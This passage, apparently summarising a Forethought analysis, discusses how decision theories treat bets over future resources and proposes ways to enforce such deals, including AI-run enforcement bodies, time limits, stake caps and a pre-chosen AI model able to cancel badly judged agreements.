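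CDT, EDT and updateless choice can all recommend signing the agreement at even odds, provided it will hold. Their recommendations differ once somebody has won. If nothing can punish the winner, CDT recommends taking everything, much as it recommends that the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker keep the $1,000. An updateless winner would share, but the loser would have needed to know this when it signed.

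Forethought looks for ways to enforce the deal from outside. The two sides could grow in step, so that breaking the agreement would never let either side win in one move. They could also build a joint enforcement body run by AI systems that both sides have inspected. A more modest deal could cover the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side is much stronger when the period ends, it can dictate the new terms. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these would work, but it is fairly unsure.

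People may also sign away things whose value they don't understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most sold them almost at once for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. An AI that trades away future resources before it has reflected could make the same mistake on a much larger scale. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, and requiring people to show they understand a deal before they enter it.

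Parties could also agree that some future AI model may cancel a deal if it finds that they judged badly given what they could have known when they signed. Losing the bet would not be grounds for cancelling, since every insurance contract leaves one side worse off in hindsight. An open-minded Alice applies a similar test to her own policy. Learning who won, like seeing how Omega's coin landed, would not justify a change, but discovering a possibility that both sides had overlooked might. The winner would have a strong incentive to claim such a discovery, so the parties would need to choose the model and what to ask it before either knows which of them will want to cancel.
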